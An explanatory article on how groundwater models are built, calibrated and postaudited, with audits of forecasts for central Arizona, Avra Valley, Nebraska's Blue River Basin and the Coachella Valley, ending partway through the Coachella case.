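# Postaudits of groundwater models and the dispute over whether such models can be validated

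## How a groundwater model is built, fitted and used to forecast

A groundwater model is a simplified version of the water beneath a region, used to calculate how that water will respond to change. The modeller supplies the amounts that people will pump out and that rain and rivers will put back, and the model returns future water levels or, in some versions, the path of a pollutant. By the early 1960s, hydrologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) were building such models to advise farmers and cities, often for decades ahead. Enough time has passed for hydrologists to compare some of the forecasts with what happened, a comparison they call a postaudit. They have also argued, notably in 1992 and 1993, over whether anyone can validate such models.

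### Water underground

An aquifer is a body of rock or sediment that stores water and lets it flow to wells, springs or rivers. The water moves slowly through pores and cracks, sometimes only a few feet a year, according to *Ground-Water Studies and Analog Models* (Robinove, 1962), a plain-language USGS guide. Differences in head, the level to which water rises in a well, drive the water from high head to low.

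The amount of water that flows through an aquifer depends on its transmissivity, which measures how easily water moves through the aquifer's full thickness. In Robinove's example, 160,000 gallons a day cross each mile of the aquifer's width when the water table slopes one foot per mile. Flow is proportional to slope, so at ten feet per mile it is 1.6 million gallons a day.

The storage coefficient is the volume of water that an aquifer releases per unit area when head falls by one unit. A cubic foot of saturated sand and gravel might hold 0.2 cubic feet of water, but only about 0.15 will drain out, because the rest clings to the grains. The storage coefficient is then 0.15, and a square mile of such an aquifer 100 feet thick stores more than three billion gallons that wells could draw on. The coefficient is far smaller where a tight layer of clay seals the aquifer from above. The pores there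 stay full, and the aquifer releases water because the water expands slightly and the rock compresses.

Recharge is water that enters an aquifer from above or from the side, such as rain that soaks past plant roots, seepage from rivers and canals, and surplus irrigation water. Wells, springs, rivers and deep-rooted plants take water out. Hydrologists call anything that adds or removes water a stress. A modeller must also state what happens at each boundary of the aquifer. For instance, no water crosses a wall of solid granite, while a large lake may hold the head beside it at a nearly constant level.

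### The flow equation

Darcy's law relates flow to head. For a block of porous material,

Q = K A (h₁ − h₂) / L

where Q is the volume of water passing through per unit of time, A is the area of the block's cross-section, h₁ and h₂ are the heads at its upstream and downstream ends, and L is the distance between them. K, the hydraulic conductivity, expresses how readily the material lets water through. Doubling the drop in head doubles the flow. The US National Academies, in a 1990 review of groundwater models, judged the law a valid approximation for the vast majority of flows. It breaks down in very coarse gravel and cavernous limestone, and hydrologists suspect that it may also fail in extremely fine pores at great depth.

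The other ingredient is conservation of mass. Picture a small square of aquifer from above. K times the aquifer's thickness is its transmissivity, T, so the flow through each unit width of a side equals T times the slope of the head there. Water cannot vanish. Whatever comes in through the sides, minus what goes out, plus recharge, minus pumping, must equal the change in the amount stored. For a square of vanishing size this bookkeeping becomes a differential equation, which Bear, Beljin and Ross (1992), in *Fundamentals of Ground-Water Modeling*, a primer from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), give in a slightly more general form:

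S ∂h/∂t = ∂/∂x (T ∂h/∂x) + ∂/∂y (T ∂h/∂y) + R − P

h is the head at map position (x, y) and time t, and S is the storage coefficient. The left side is the rate at which water goes into storage under each unit of area. The two terms containing T are the net inflow from neighbouring parts of the aquifer in the x and y directions. R is the recharge rate and P is the pumping rate, both per unit of area. When a new well starts pumping, P rises and the left side turns negative, so the head falls. The head then slopes more steeply towards the well, so more water flows in from the sides, and a funnel-shaped depression spreads outwards as long as pumping exceeds the supply.

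The equation treats flow as horizontal. Bear and colleagues defend this for regional work, where an aquifer may be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and only tens or hundreds of metres thick. They advise against it within about one and a half to two aquifer thicknesses of wells, springs and rivers. To get a unique solution, the modeller must also specify the head everywhere at the starting date and the conditions at the boundaries.

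To follow a dissolved contaminant, the modeller needs a second equation, which balances the contaminant's mass. The flow equation supplies the average speed of the water, which is K times the slope of the head, divided by the fraction of the aquifer that consists of connected pores. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1978), in *Computer Model of Two-Dimensional Solute Transport and Dispersion in Ground Water*, list four processes that change a concentration: moving water carries the chemical along, small variations in velocity spread it out (dispersion), water of another composition enters and mixes, and chemical reactions add or remove some of it. Their program left out reactions. For each process the modeller has to estimate further quantities, usually from less evidence. *Groundwater flow and transport modeling*, a review of the field, found that data were generally sufficient for calibrating flow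 models but lacking for contaminant models.

### From a picture of the aquifer to a forecast

The steps in building and using a groundwater model have changed little since the 1960s, so an early study can illustrate them. Anderson (1968), in *Electrical-Analog Analysis of Ground-Water Depletion in Central Arizona*, set out to forecast water levels under 3,500 square miles of desert basin around Phoenix. More than 4,000 irrigation wells supplied 80 per cent of the water used there, and the water table was dropping 20 feet a year in places.

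A modeller starts with a conceptual model, which is a picture of the layers, boundaries, sources and processes that matter. In Anderson's, impermeable mountains ringed a basin full of sediment, and inflow roughly balanced outflow until 1923, after which pumping dominated. The sediment had three layers, with silt and clay between two beds of sand and gravel, but Anderson treated the top 1,000 to 1,200 feet as a single layer because few data existed for anything deeper. This simplification would become less accurate as the water table sank towards the less productive clay, and Anderson named it as the main limit on how far ahead the model could forecast.

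Once modellers have a conceptual model, they give it parameters, which are mainly the values of T and S from place to place. Choosing between 0.19 and 0.15 for S is a decision about a parameter, while the conceptual model covers such matters as whether the clay needs its own layer and whether a river feeds or drains the aquifer. The two are not fully separate, because a parameter's value depends on the model used to obtain it. Bear and colleagues point out that hydrologists speak of "the aquifer's" transmissivity when the figure belongs to a model of the aquifer, often one that assumes the rock is uniform and extends infinitely in every direction.

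The modeller next has to solve the equation. Real aquifers are too irregular for an exact formula, so a computer program divides the map into cells and the years into time steps, then balances the water in every cell. Each cell has a single value of head, so cell size matters. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Ground-Water Flow Models*, Reilly and Harbaugh (2004) simulated two wells 200 feet apart. With cells 300 feet wide, both wells fell into one cell and acted as a single well pumping at twice the rate. With 100-foot cells, each well had its own cell. The two versions agreed closely beyond 500 feet from the wells but differed markedly near them.

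Anderson had no such program and used an electrical analogue, as many hydrologists did until the early 1970s. An analogue solved the flow equation with a network of components in which current obeys an equation of the same form. Resistors represented the aquifer's resistance to flow, with low resistance where transmissivity was high, and capacitors represented storage. Voltage represented head. Anderson's network had a junction for every square mile, on a scale of one inch to the mile. Drawing current from it simulated pumping, with microseconds representing years, and an oscilloscope traced the falling voltage, which represented the water level in a well. Hydrologists later audited Anderson's forecast and a 1965 forecast for the Blue River Basin in Nebraska, which also came from an electrical analogue.

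Modellers estimate parameter values from field evidence, which is usually poorer than they would like. Central Arizona had too few pumping tests designed to measure transmissivity, so Anderson estimated it from each well's yield divided by the drop in water level during pumping. He multiplied the result by about 2,000, a factor derived from a few sites where the transmissivity was known. To estimate storage, he compared the volume of water pumped from large areas with the volume of sediment drained by the pumping. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.20, and the first version of the model used 0.19 everywhere.

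The modeler then calibrates the model, a step also called history matching, by adjusting its parameters until its output agrees with past observations. Anderson ran the model with the pumping record from 1923 to 1964 and compared the resulting map of water-level decline with the measured one. The model was wrong over about half the area, and it gave too little decline near Stanfield and northeast of Gilbert. Anderson lowered the storage coefficient to 0.15 in some places, where the sediment was fine-grained, and to 0.10 in another, where the gravel was cemented. With a lower coefficient, the aquifer releases less water for each foot of decline in head, so the same pumping lowers the head further.

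Along the Gila River, the model simulated too much water-level decline. The ground there had once been waterlogged and had lost water to the river, plants and the air. Pumping lowered the water table and reduced those losses, which left more water for the wells. The first version of the model omitted this effect, so Anderson added the saved water as recharge. This corrected the conceptual model, although it came from the same round of trial and error as the new storage coefficients. Reilly and Harbaugh count both kinds of change as calibration in the broad sense, and reserve the narrow sense for adjusting input data to match observed heads and flows.

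By Anderson's figures, wells withdrew 80 million acre-feet between 1923 and 1964 (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The water table fell by an average of 140 feet over 3,500 square miles, which at a storage coefficient of 0.19 equals about 60 million acre-feet of water from storage. If Anderson's figures are right, the other 20 million came from recharge and reduced natural losses.

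Anderson judged the fit by comparing maps for three periods, 1923–42, 1923–52 and 1923–64, and concluded that the model had "proved to be a valid representation" of the system for those years. Later modellers added numerical measures. *Ground-Water Modeling Issues in Ground-Water Development* (van der Heijde, 1992) recommends one called the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between measured and computed head. Squaring the differences prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling. Computers can also search for the best-fitting values automatically. Even with these refinements, different models can fit the same observations equally well, a problem called nonuniqueness.

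The last input to a forecast is the future stresses on the aquifer, which here meant guessing how much people would pump. Anderson assumed that pumping would stay at its 1958–64 average of 3.2 million acre-feet a year, with the wells in the same places. Under that assumption, the water table would fall by a further 50 feet on average by 1974 and 100 feet by 1984, and near Stanfield it would drop to more than 700 feet below the surface. Anderson thought the assumed pumping was probably too high, since deeper water costs more to lift and some farmers would give up marginal land, and warned that the forecast declines would be too large as a result. The forecast therefore gave the water levels to expect only if the model was right and pumping went as assumed.

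### Who needed forecasts of decades or longer

Water planners were the first to use groundwater models. They wanted to know how long a supply would last, how far apart to drill wells and when pumping would cost more than the crop was worth. Robinove noted that finding the effect of 50 years of pumping by experiment would take 50 years, and the answer would come too late to use. In California's upper Coachella Valley, planners intended to let imported Colorado River water soak into the ground. *Analog Model Study of the Ground-Water Basin of the Upper Coachella Valley* used an electrical model to simulate the planned recharge and projected pumping from 1968 to 2000, and predicted that water levels would rise by up to 200 feet at one spot.

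Regulators became involved in groundwater modelling because of pollution. A decision about a contaminated site often depends on a number that nobody can yet measure, such as the concentration of a pollutant that will reach a drinking-water well years from now. The National Academies' *Issues in the Development and Use of Models*, a chapter of the 1990 review, describes how the EPA worked backwards from such figures to decide how clean the soil at a site had to be, and used models to estimate how long different clean-up methods would take.

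Radioactive waste required much longer forecasts, because it stays dangerous for many thousands of years and groundwater is a likely route for its escape from a deep repository. When the National Academies wrote, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had received no application to license a repository for high-level waste and expected none before 1995. Modellers worked on the candidate site anyway. *Guidelines for model calibration and application to flow simulation* (Hill, D'Agnese and Faunt, 2000) describes work on a flow model of the Death Valley region, which includes Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then the potential site of the national repository.

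An official who must approve a clean-up plan or a repository cannot wait for the outcome and usually cannot check the hydrology. The National Academies observed that a judge or jury may have to choose between two conclusions that both rest on seemingly competent models. Agencies, courts and public officials therefore wanted a standard for certifying a model's results, or at least the computer program behind them, as "validated". The National Academies took the underlying aim to be reducing the risk of bad decisions, and added that this risk depends on how people use a model as well as on how accurate it is.

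## What a postaudit is and how it separates sources of error

A postaudit compares a model's forecast with observations made after the forecast. For example, Anderson's Arizona forecast gave water levels for 1974, and Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, later compared the predicted declines with the measured ones.

Calibration uses observations that the modeller already has. Some modellers withhold the last years of the record, calibrate on the rest and check the model against the withheld part. This is a harder test than matching the calibration data, but unlike forecasters, these modellers can look up how much people pumped in the withheld years and adjust the model if it does badly.

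Routine updating uses new observations to improve a model. USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* recommends continued monitoring and periodic re-evaluation for any model still in use. But once hydrologists have recalibrated a model to new data, its agreement with those data no longer tests its predictions, so the audit has to come before the update. Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard (2023), in *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions*, propose a protocol in which the auditor first tests the original predictions against new data and estimates how uncertain they were. The auditor then revises the conceptual model, recalibrates it and estimates the uncertainty of the new version.

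### Carrying out an audit

The auditor starts by recovering the original forecast and the assumptions behind it. An old map of predicted declines is enough to measure the error, but explaining the error usually requires the model itself, with its parameters, boundaries and assumed pumping. USGS therefore asks modellers to document and archive their models carefully. If the forecast was made on an electrical analogue, the auditor may also have to translate a network of resistors into a computer program.

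Keeping a protected record from the start avoids some of this work. *Predictors and Orchestrators* (2026) describes an automated system that forecasts conditions in karst aquifers (limestone riddled with channels). The system logs each forecast on the day it is issued. When the matching observation arrives, the system adds the observed value and the error, then locks the entry.

The auditor next collects the heads measured since the forecast, along with records of pumping and other stresses. For each well, the error is the predicted decline minus the observed decline. The mean of these errors is the bias, which shows whether the forecast was too high or too low overall. Their standard deviation measures the scatter, or how much the error varied from well to well. The two combine into the root mean square error:

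RMSE² = bias² + scatter²

A bias of 12 m and a scatter of 5 m give a root mean square error of 13 m. That figure alone does not show whether the model was wrong by a similar amount everywhere or by different amounts at different wells. The correlation between predicted and observed declines shows whether the largest declines occurred where the model predicted them. Bias does not affect the correlation, so a forecast of twice the observed decline at every well would still have a perfect correlation.

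Konikow's audit shows why it is useful to measure bias and scatter separately. Anderson had assumed too much pumping, which could explain the bias but not the scatter, because the largest errors in predicted decline did not occur where the errors in pumping were largest.

A forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest is a no-change forecast, in which every head stays at its last measured level. If water levels were already falling steadily, extending that trend gives a fairer baseline. A model that predicts no better than either baseline has not made the forecast more accurate, however well it represents the physics.

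Finally, the auditor reruns the model with the stresses that occurred in place of the assumed ones, leaving everything else alone. Any adjustment of the parameters at this point would turn the rerun into another calibration. If F is the forecast decline, R the decline in the rerun and O the observed decline, then

F − O = (F − R) + (R − O)

The scenario error, F − R, comes from wrong assumptions about future stresses. The model error, R − O, remains when the model has the right stresses.

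### Two invented audits

Suppose modellers made forecasts for two valleys, Eastvale and Westvale. They assumed that wells in each valley would pump 50 million cubic metres a year, and the water-level decline predicted by the model is proportional to pumping. Farmers then pumped only 30 million a year in Eastvale and 80 million in Westvale.

| | Eastvale | Westvale |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast decline (F) | 30 m | 10 m |
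| Decline in the rerun (R) | 18 m | 16 m |
| Observed decline (O) | 12 m | 10 m |
| Scenario error (F − R) | 12 m | −6 m |
| Model error (R − O) | 6 m | 6 m |
| Total error (F − O) | 18 m | 0 m |

The Eastvale forecast was 18 m too high. Two-thirds of that error came from a poor estimate of how much farmers would pump, and one-third came from the model. A no-change forecast would have missed by only 12 m, so planners would have done better without the model. With the correct pumping, however, the model misses by 6 m, half the error of the no-change forecast, so it was still a useful model of the aquifer.

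The Westvale forecast was exactly right, and an auditor who stopped there would find no error. The rerun shows that two errors of 6 m cancelled each other out. Farmers pumped more than the modellers expected, but the water level fell less in response to pumping than the model calculated. If planners now used the same model with a correct pumping figure, their next forecast would be worse.

In the Blue River Basin, the 1965 forecast of water-level declines by 1982 was roughly the right size, but according to USGS the modellers had greatly underestimated irrigation. With the actual withdrawals, the model would have predicted far more decline than the wells showed.

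This split is less exact than it looks. In Eastvale's model, the head falls by 0.6 m for each million cubic metres pumped per year, whereas in the real aquifer it fell by 0.4 m. If the aquifer also responds in proportion to pumping, a perfect model would have forecast a fall of 20 m under the assumed pumping. The wrong pumping figure would then account for 8 m of the error (20 minus 12) and the faulty model for 10 m (30 minus 20), instead of 12 m and 6 m. The figures differ because the model exaggerated the effect of the pumping that never happened, and the rerun counts that exaggeration as scenario error. An auditor can seldom correct for this, because nobody observed the aquifer under the assumed pumping. When people pump less than expected, a rerun therefore understates the error of an over-sensitive model.

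Where wells have no meters, the "actual" pumping rates used in a postaudit are themselves estimates, and any errors in them are counted as model error.

The rerun also doesn't show what is wrong with the model. Carrera and Pool (2014), in *Addressing Conceptual Model Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Model Prediction Errors*, divide the sources of error into parameters, future stresses and model concepts. They judge the concepts to be the largest source in long-term predictions and the hardest to assess. A rerun removes only the error from future stresses. To investigate the other sources, the auditor has to build alternative models. Kidmose and colleagues did this when they audited a model that engineers had used to design a motorway at Silkeborg in Denmark, where excavations had exposed the geology. They made one new model with corrected geology and the old calibration data, and another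 that also used the pumping and water levels recorded during construction. Comparing the versions helps to show how much the predictions depend on the assumed geology and how much on the calibration data.

### How long to wait

A postaudit done soon after pumping starts tests a model very little. Most heads have barely changed by then, so a good model, a bad model and a forecast of no change all predict nearly the same heads.

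The flow equation gives a rough estimate of how long an auditor must wait to test a forecast. A change at one place takes on the order of S L² / T to affect water levels at a distance L, where S is the storage coefficient and T is the transmissivity. If the transmissivity is 1,000 square metres a day and the distance is 10 km, a storage coefficient of 0.15, typical of an aquifer whose pores drain, gives 15,000 days, or about 41 years. A coefficient of 0.0001, as in an aquifer sealed by clay, gives ten days. Wells near the pumping respond much sooner in either case, so an auditor may be able to judge a forecast for the middle of a wellfield decades before one for the edge of the basin.

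Aquifers often respond more slowly than modellers expect. In *Post Audit of a Numerical Prediction of Wellfield Drawdown*, Stewart and Langevin (1999) examined a 1981 model of a Florida wellfield that simulated 75 days of pumping without recharge. The simulation was reasonable for short-term effects near the wells but badly understated the long-term effects of pumping. Water levels in the linked aquifers could take hundreds of days or several years to settle, and they kept declining slowly for years. An audit on day 75 would probably not have revealed this error.

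Hydrologists have a rule of thumb, reported by the geochemist Nordstrom (2012), that a forecast should extend no further into the future than the calibration record extends into the past. Anderson had 41 years of records and forecast only 10 years ahead, but the forecast still failed. The rule may be a sensible upper bound, but following it does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

Some forecasts reach too far into the future to be audited. *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* (Oreskes, 2003) cites the US Department of Energy's figures for radioactive releases at Yucca Mountain ten thousand years from now. An auditor could check such a model's predictions for the next few decades, but the processes that matter over ten thousand years may hardly have begun by then.

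### When the assumed future does not arrive

If a city never drills the wells that a forecast assumed, the forecast has not failed, because it depended on those wells. An auditor can still test the model by rerunning it with the stresses that did occur, but the test covers only those stresses. If they were milder than planned, the auditor learns little about how the aquifer would have behaved under the heavy pumping that prompted the study.

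A forecast can itself cause scenario error. Farmers who read that their wells will run dry may pump less or sell their farms, so a large error may mean that people heeded the warning. An auditor who has only the final water levels cannot distinguish this from a careless guess about pumping.

A plan may also go ahead late. *Model-supported decision-making at a contaminated sediment site* (2021) audits forecasts of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in a creek and its fish. The forecasts assumed that the clean-up would be complete in 2006, but it took until 2011. Meanwhile, concentrations in the springs feeding the creek kept falling by about 6 per cent a year, so the auditors multiplied the predicted water concentrations by 0.70 before comparing them with measurements. This adjustment is reasonable, but it is weaker than rerunning the model because the adjusted figure is partly the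 auditors' own work, made after the event. An audit should report the original figure beside it.

Which error matters also depends on who is asking. A planner who spent money because of the Eastvale forecast was misled by the whole 18 m, whatever its source, while a hydrologist deciding whether to use the model again cares mostly about the 6 m.

### Which models get audited

Very few groundwater models are postaudited. Kidmose and colleagues say that a lack of such studies prompted their own, and their paper cites only about ten earlier audits, published between 1985 and 2022. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* (2005) notes that most modelling textbooks suggest an audit, yet nobody had made one a routine part of the Sundre work. Nordstrom doubts that stricter testing of models, which most people would find tedious, would bring much funding or prestige.

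The models that get a postaudit are not a random sample. Someone must have kept the model, continued measuring the wells and found money for the audit. This favours large public studies, such as those of the USGS, whose models may be better than the average consultant's. But a forecast that has visibly gone wrong attracts attention, and a surprising failure makes a more interesting paper than a success. The first bias could make groundwater models look more accurate than they are and the second less accurate, and nobody knows which is stronger.

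Oreskes writes that the vast majority of audited predictions failed, some in the wrong direction, but she includes economic and social forecasts, and her evidence on groundwater comes largely from four publications with Konikow as first author. The audits are good evidence that competent hydrologists can make large errors, and of how they make them, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for groundwater models in general.

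Oreskes also summarises Konikow as finding that models typically failed because stresses such as pumping, irrigation and urban growth changed unexpectedly. In Arizona, such changes explain the bias but not the scatter, so a reader of her summary could conclude too easily that better pumping forecasts would have solved the problem.

### Whether a postaudit can validate a model

Mary Anderson (not the Anderson of the Arizona study) and William Woessner reviewed five postaudits in *The role of the post audit in model validation* (1992) and doubted that a postaudit can validate a model.

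Five disappointing audits would not be enough to establish this. The forecasts may have failed because of their pumping assumptions, for example, and a better model might still pass. The stronger reason for doubt is that a model could pass an audit without being valid. In *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes*, Castle and Hendry show that a poor economic model can forecast well and a valid one badly, and the Westvale figures show that the same is true of groundwater models. Nordstrom adds that the measurements may be wrong, or that the model may agree with sound measurements for the wrong reasons.

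A rerun addresses part of this objection, since it would have revealed the Westvale error. But it cannot reveal errors that cancel each other out. A storage coefficient that is too low exaggerates the decline in heads, while too much recharge reduces it, so a model with both errors can reproduce the observed heads under one pattern of pumping and fail under another. Anderson and Woessner's doubt therefore still applies if validation means showing that a model represents the aquifer correctly.

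The argument that groundwater models cannot be validated is less convincing if validation means only that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. At Silkeborg, the original model came close to predicting how much water builders had to pump to lower the water table, which was the figure they needed, although the audit found that the model had understated its uncertainty. The builders had already relied on the forecast by the time of the audit. An audit always comes too late for the decision that the forecast was meant to inform, but it can help with a later decision about the same aquifer if the new stresses resemble the old ones.

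Konikow gave other reasons for audits in a 1986 paper, where he recommended studying a forecast's errors to understand the aquifer better and to decide whether a revised model is worth building. He returned to the subject in a book chapter, *The value of postaudits in groundwater model applications* (1995). He and Bredehoeft argued in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) that testing can improve a model even though it can never prove one. The Sundre audit supports this view of what audits are for. The Sundre model counted as a good one given the data available when the modellers built it. But they had left out part of the hydrologic system, and the resulting artificial boundaries affected the results more than they expected. According to the audit's abstract, only a postaudit would have revealed this fault.

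## Postaudits of water-level forecasts

### Central Arizona

In central Arizona, water levels fell much less than Anderson had forecast. Konikow compared the predicted and measured changes from 1965 to 1974 in 77 wells. The predicted decline exceeded the measured one by an average of 73 feet, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet. Together these give the root mean square error:

√(73² + 47²) = √(5,329 + 2,209) ≈ 87 feet

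That is a large error, given that Anderson had forecast an average decline of only 50 feet across the whole area. Most of the 77 wells were probably in heavily pumped districts, where he had forecast larger declines. If the wells had been typical of the whole area, an average error of 73 feet would mean that the water table had risen.

The predicted and measured changes also correlated poorly, so the forecast was little help in identifying the districts that would fare worst. Extending past trends would probably have done no better, because Anderson's model predicted that water levels in the main pumping districts would keep falling at about the same rate.

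A rough calculation suggests that pumping must have fallen short of Anderson's assumption by about a third or somewhat more to produce the bias. If the wells represent the 800,000 acres of cultivated farmland, then with a storage coefficient of 0.19, 73 feet of decline beneath that land corresponds to about 11 million acre-feet. Over ten years, this is 1.1 million acre-feet a year, or about a third of the pumping Anderson assumed. The real shortfall would have to be somewhat larger, because lighter pumping also draws in less water from the surrounding land.

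The scatter is harder to explain. The errors in head should be largest where Anderson assumed the most pumping if he overestimated it by the same percentage everywhere, or in particular districts if he overestimated it only there. In both cases, a map of the errors in head should resemble a map of the errors in pumping, because the effects of pumping stay fairly local in this aquifer. By the S L² / T estimate, Anderson's values of transmissivity and storage imply that a change in head spreads only one to four miles in ten years, while the study area covers 3,500 square miles.

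Konikow found no such resemblance and concluded that the model probably had other faults. He suspected that one was its single layer, although Anderson had expected the areas where the water table sank into the clay to remain small for 20 years. Clay yields less water than gravel, so with the same pumping the water table would fall faster there than the model calculated. This could have added to the scatter, but it would have reduced the bias.

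The other cause Konikow suspected was land subsidence. When pumping lowers the head, clay beds compact and the ground above them sinks. The compacting clay releases water, which replaces some of what the wells remove and slows the decline in head. A model without this process predicts too much decline, especially where the clay is thick. Konikow's comparison makes it unlikely that pumping errors alone caused the scatter, but it cannot show how much either suspected cause contributed.

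### Avra Valley, Arizona

A second Arizona forecast assumed nearly the right total pumping, but its predicted water levels were still wrong by up to 100 feet. The forecast was for Avra Valley, which lies beside Tucson, a city that in 1985 depended entirely on groundwater. In 1972 the hydrologist Moosburner used an electrical analogue to predict the valley's water levels for 1985. Hanson (1996), in *Postaudit of Head and Transmissivity Estimates and Ground-Water Flow Models*, compared the prediction with a map of the measured levels.

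In the north-central part of the valley, Moosburner had predicted 50 to 100 feet too much decline. The city of Tucson had retired farmland there, and water from irrigation and streams had soaked down to the aquifer. In the south, the predicted decline was 50 to 100 feet too small. Moosburner had correctly estimated how much each well in the city's wellfield would pump, but had expected only about half as many wells.

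These errors had opposite signs, so an average over the whole valley could have hidden them. In Avra Valley, unlike in central Arizona, the errors in head matched the errors in the location of pumping. A correct total for the valley was of little use to a city choosing where to drill.

Hanson attributed most of the forecast's error to the location of pumping, but also suspected the single-layer design and the values used for recharge, storage and transmissivity. Two later computer models show roughly how much such choices matter. The Arizona Department of Water Resources used a one-layer model of Avra Valley and the neighbouring Tucson basin, while USGS used a two-layer model of Avra Valley alone. In places their storage coefficients differed by as much as 0.1 and their transmissivities by as much as 30,000 square feet a day. These differences, along with some in net pumping, caused the simulated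 water levels for 1960 to 1979 to differ by up to 40 feet in places. Where the two models had the same parameters, their simulated declines were similar to each other and to the measurements. Both models' simulated heads differed most from the measured heads after their calibration periods had ended.

In the two-layer model, about 20 per cent of the flow in the basin passed between the layers, but when Hanson ran it with a single layer, the fit to measured heads did not change significantly. Vertical flow therefore seemed to matter in some places but to have little effect on the fit for the whole valley. This weakens the case against single-layer models only slightly, because a model that fits past heads with one layer can still need a second for a forecast.

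Hanson also tried ten variants of the two-layer model, with different recharge, transmissivity and inflow. The best combination reduced the average error in the heads of 1940, before heavy pumping, from about 6 feet to almost zero, and the root mean square error from 16 feet to 13. But it did no better for the period of development from 1940 to 1985. Hanson suggested that different periods may need different conceptual models, or at least quantities such as recharge that vary over time.

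Hanson judged that land subsidence was probably not a major cause of the errors before 1985. But leaving it out of forecasts for 1986 to 2025 could add more than 40 feet of error. Most permanent compaction of clay happens after the head drops below its previous lowest level, so compaction may have little effect during calibration and a large one decades later. The 40-foot figure is the difference between simulations with and without subsidence, so it is itself a forecast. Now that 2025 has passed, hydrologists could compare both simulations with measured heads.

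Subsidence could still be a cause of the scatter in central Arizona, despite Hanson's finding for the years before 1985. Water levels there had fallen by as much as 360 feet by 1964, so compaction may have mattered earlier than in Avra Valley.

The measurements in the Avra Valley audit were also uncertain. Hanson estimated that the map of heads in 1985 was about 50 per cent more uncertain than the map for 1940. In part of the valley, some water had probably collected above the main water table after decades of irrigation, and wells that tapped this water could give misleading levels. Some of the apparent model error there may be error in the observations.

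### Blue River Basin, Nebraska

In 1965 a USGS hydrologist forecast how irrigation would affect water levels and streams in Nebraska's Blue River Basin by 1982. The forecast had other errors besides the underestimate of pumping described earlier. In the model, almost all the net pumping came from storage in a single aquifer within the basin. Alley and Emery (1986), in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, concluded that the model allowed too little for water from other sources and that its storage coefficients were probably too low.

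A water balance shows how these errors offset one another. Over a whole basin,

average decline = (water pumped − water from other sources) / (S × area)

where the other sources include streams that lose water to the aquifer. An underestimate of pumping makes the forecast decline too small. An underestimate of either the other sources or S makes it too large.

A hypothetical basin covers 1,000 square kilometres. The modeller assumes that farmers will pump one cubic kilometre of water in total, all of it from storage, and that S is 0.10, so the model forecasts that the water table will fall by 10 metres. The farmers actually pump 1.8 cubic kilometres, of which 0.45 comes from other sources, and S is 0.15. The water table falls by 9 metres, so the forecast looks accurate. But rerunning the model with the correct pumping gives a decline of 18 metres, twice the true figure.

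Accounts differ on how accurate the Nebraska forecast was. USGS's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time* describes the predicted and measured declines as "somewhat similar in magnitude", although the measured pattern was more complex. Alley and Emery say the model overestimated the declines even though its pumping figure was too low. The two accounts are compatible if the overestimate was modest, and in both, the model exaggerated the effect of each unit of pumping.

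The 1965 forecast may have been less accurate for streamflow than for water levels in wells. Alley and Emery found some evidence that pumping had reduced streamflow more than the model predicted. That would fit the rest of their diagnosis, since water drawn from a stream does not have to come from storage in the aquifer.

The modeller had little evidence that could have revealed these faults. Farmers had not yet pumped much by 1965, and water levels had fallen significantly only in the north of the basin. USGS notes that audits commonly find the calibration period was too short to reveal processes that become important under heavier pumping. Twenty years later the basin's basic hydrology was still in doubt, and Alley and Emery thought this greatly limited the reliability of any groundwater model of the basin. A better pumping forecast alone would therefore not have made the model reliable.

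Anderson assumed too much pumping and the Nebraska modeller assumed too little, so a planner could not have corrected both forecasts with the same rule of thumb.

### Upper Coachella Valley, California

The Coachella forecast concerned a plan to refill an aquifer. Water levels around Palm Springs had fallen by more than 100 feet since 1936, and by the early 1970s they were dropping about 5 feet a year. Two local water agencies bought water from northern California, but no aqueduct carried it to the valley, so they exchanged it for water from the Colorado River. From 1973 they released this water into ponds on a riverbed, where it soaked into the ground.

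USGS's *Predicted Water-Level and Water-Quality Effects of Artificial Recharge* (1978), by Lindsay Swain, forecast water levels near Palm Springs with and without artificial recharge. Without it, they would fall 40 feet below their 1974 level by 1981, 120 feet by 1991 and 200 feet by 2000. If recharge increased as planned, from about 7,500 acre-feet in 1973 to 61,200 acre-feet a year from 1990, they would be only 20 feet below their 1974 level in 1991 and would return to it by 2000. The earlier *Analog Model Study of the Ground-Water Basin of the Upper Coachella Valley* had predicted a rise at the recharge site of 20 feet by 1980 and 130 feet by 1990.

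Swain tested the model more thoroughly than Anderson had tested the Arizona one. He adjusted recharge and transmissivity to match the water levels of 1936, then adjusted storage coefficients to match the changes from 1936 to 1968. He then compared the model with measurements from 1968 to 1974, which he had not used in the fitting.

The agencies then recharged far more water than planned. They diverted 252,000 acre-feet in 1985 and 298,000 in 1986, four to five times the highest rate in the forecast. Between 1985 and 1987, water levels in the recharge area rose by 300 to 400 feet. Most of the difference between the original forecast and the outcome would therefore be due to the extra recharge.

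Reichard and Meadows (1992), in *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, ran Swain's model with the recharge and pumping of 1979 to 1986. Changing only these inputs would have separated scenario error from model error, but they also had to change one boundary. Swain had held heads constant along the southeastern edge, where measured levels were falling by 1 to 3 feet a year, so Reichard and Meadows used the measured levels instead.

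At most of the wells Reichard and Meadows examined, the simulated levels matched the measured ones reasonably well until 1984. In 1985 and 1986, the simulated rise near the ponds was much larger than the measured rise. They considered three possible causes of this difference.

The model's transmissivity might have been too low, because as the water table rose, a greater thickness of sediment filled with water and more water could flow away sideways. With 350 feet added to the thickness near the ponds, the simulated rise was still much too large.

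Overstated recharge figures could explain the well levels only if the agencies had recharged no more than 150,000 acre-feet a year, which is 60,000 to 100,000 less than the records implied. Gauges measured the water released into the river, and local officials reported that none had escaped past the ponds. Evaporation could not plausibly account for the difference either.

That left the storage coefficient, which Swain had set at 0.02 around the ponds. If no water spread sideways, a given volume would raise the water table five times as far with a coefficient of 0.02 as with one of 0.10. Reichard and Meadows raised the value to between 0.10 and 0.15, in line with the rest of the valley. The match improved greatly for 1985 and 1986 but became slightly worse for 1979 to 1984.

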